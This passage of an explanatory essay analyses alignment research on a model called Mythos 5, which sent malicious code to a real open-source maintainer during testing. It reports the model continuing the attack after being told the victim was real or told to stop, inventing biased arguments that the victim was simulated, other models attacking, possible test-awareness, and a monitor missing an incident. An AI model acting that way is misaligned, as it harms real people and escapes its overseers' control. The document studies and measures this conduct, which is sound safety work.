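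Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because of this mistake, telling it that they were real people should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a fully simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times with each number of statements, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

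Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. But with about four statements, its answers to questions began to describe attacking as harmful and outside the limits of the task more often than not. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The design resembles Wilson and Donnerstein's jury experiments, in which participants' beliefs about the consequences changed their verdicts. Here, the information changed what the model said about the attack but not whether it attacked. A psychologist who had only asked the direct question to check that the information had registered would have expected the model's actions to change too.

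Because the researchers varied only the information, they can say that it made little or no difference at this point in this task. With 25 attacks in 25 runs, the true rate is probably above 86%. The rate after the explicit instruction is less certain, between about 3% and 31%. These figures don't show how often Mythos 5 would get into such a situation. The instruction appeared in the model's own summary, and an instruction from a user might have worked better.

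The replay is less informative about other models, because they had to continue a plan that Mythos 5 had already begun. Most of the other models tested also continued the attack in some runs, although when the researchers questioned them separately, they said it would harm real people. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a separate analysis by Anthropic in which Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

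Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in a form of "motivated reasoning". Summerfield and colleagues might object to the term, but it is based on behaviour that could be counted. Järviniemi's team listed 15 clearly bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, such as that someone who uses AI coding tools must be simulated. All 15 favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

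To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. The newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had rates of 0.3% and 0%. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked because it expected no real victims, since in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

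The July incident is a good reason not to dismiss misconduct when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real, because it may also write this when there are real victims.

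### What incident reports can show

Several developers published reports in 2026 of models attacking or gaining access to real systems without permission. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. These reports show that the behaviour occurs outside simulated environments. But many describe tests that accidentally reached the real world, so they are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

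Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases like this. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

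Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts is about one in 2.3 million, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance. Most of the transcripts probably gave it no reason to. If *k* is the number of incidents found, *n* the number of opportunities and *d* the share of incidents that a search detects, the rate is

*r* = *k*/(*nd*)

Suppose that only 400 of the transcripts (*n*) involved a difficult hacking task with real targets within reach, and that the search would detect half of the incidents (*d* = 0.5). The rate would then be 4/(400 × 0.5), or 2%. Anthropic's search makes it less likely that similar incidents went unnoticed, but nobody has published *n* or *d*. Detection is a concern. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look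 justified.

AISI's incident report gives a clearer denominator, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). That is about 8% of runs, under unusually permissive conditions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, which The Hacker News rightly calls "a count, not a rate". If Mythos 5 had done 110 of the runs and Sol only 12, both would have averaged about one action for every six runs. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, so the 19 are not independent.

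Developers could make their incident reports much more useful by also counting the runs in which a model had the same opportunity to misbehave but didn't.
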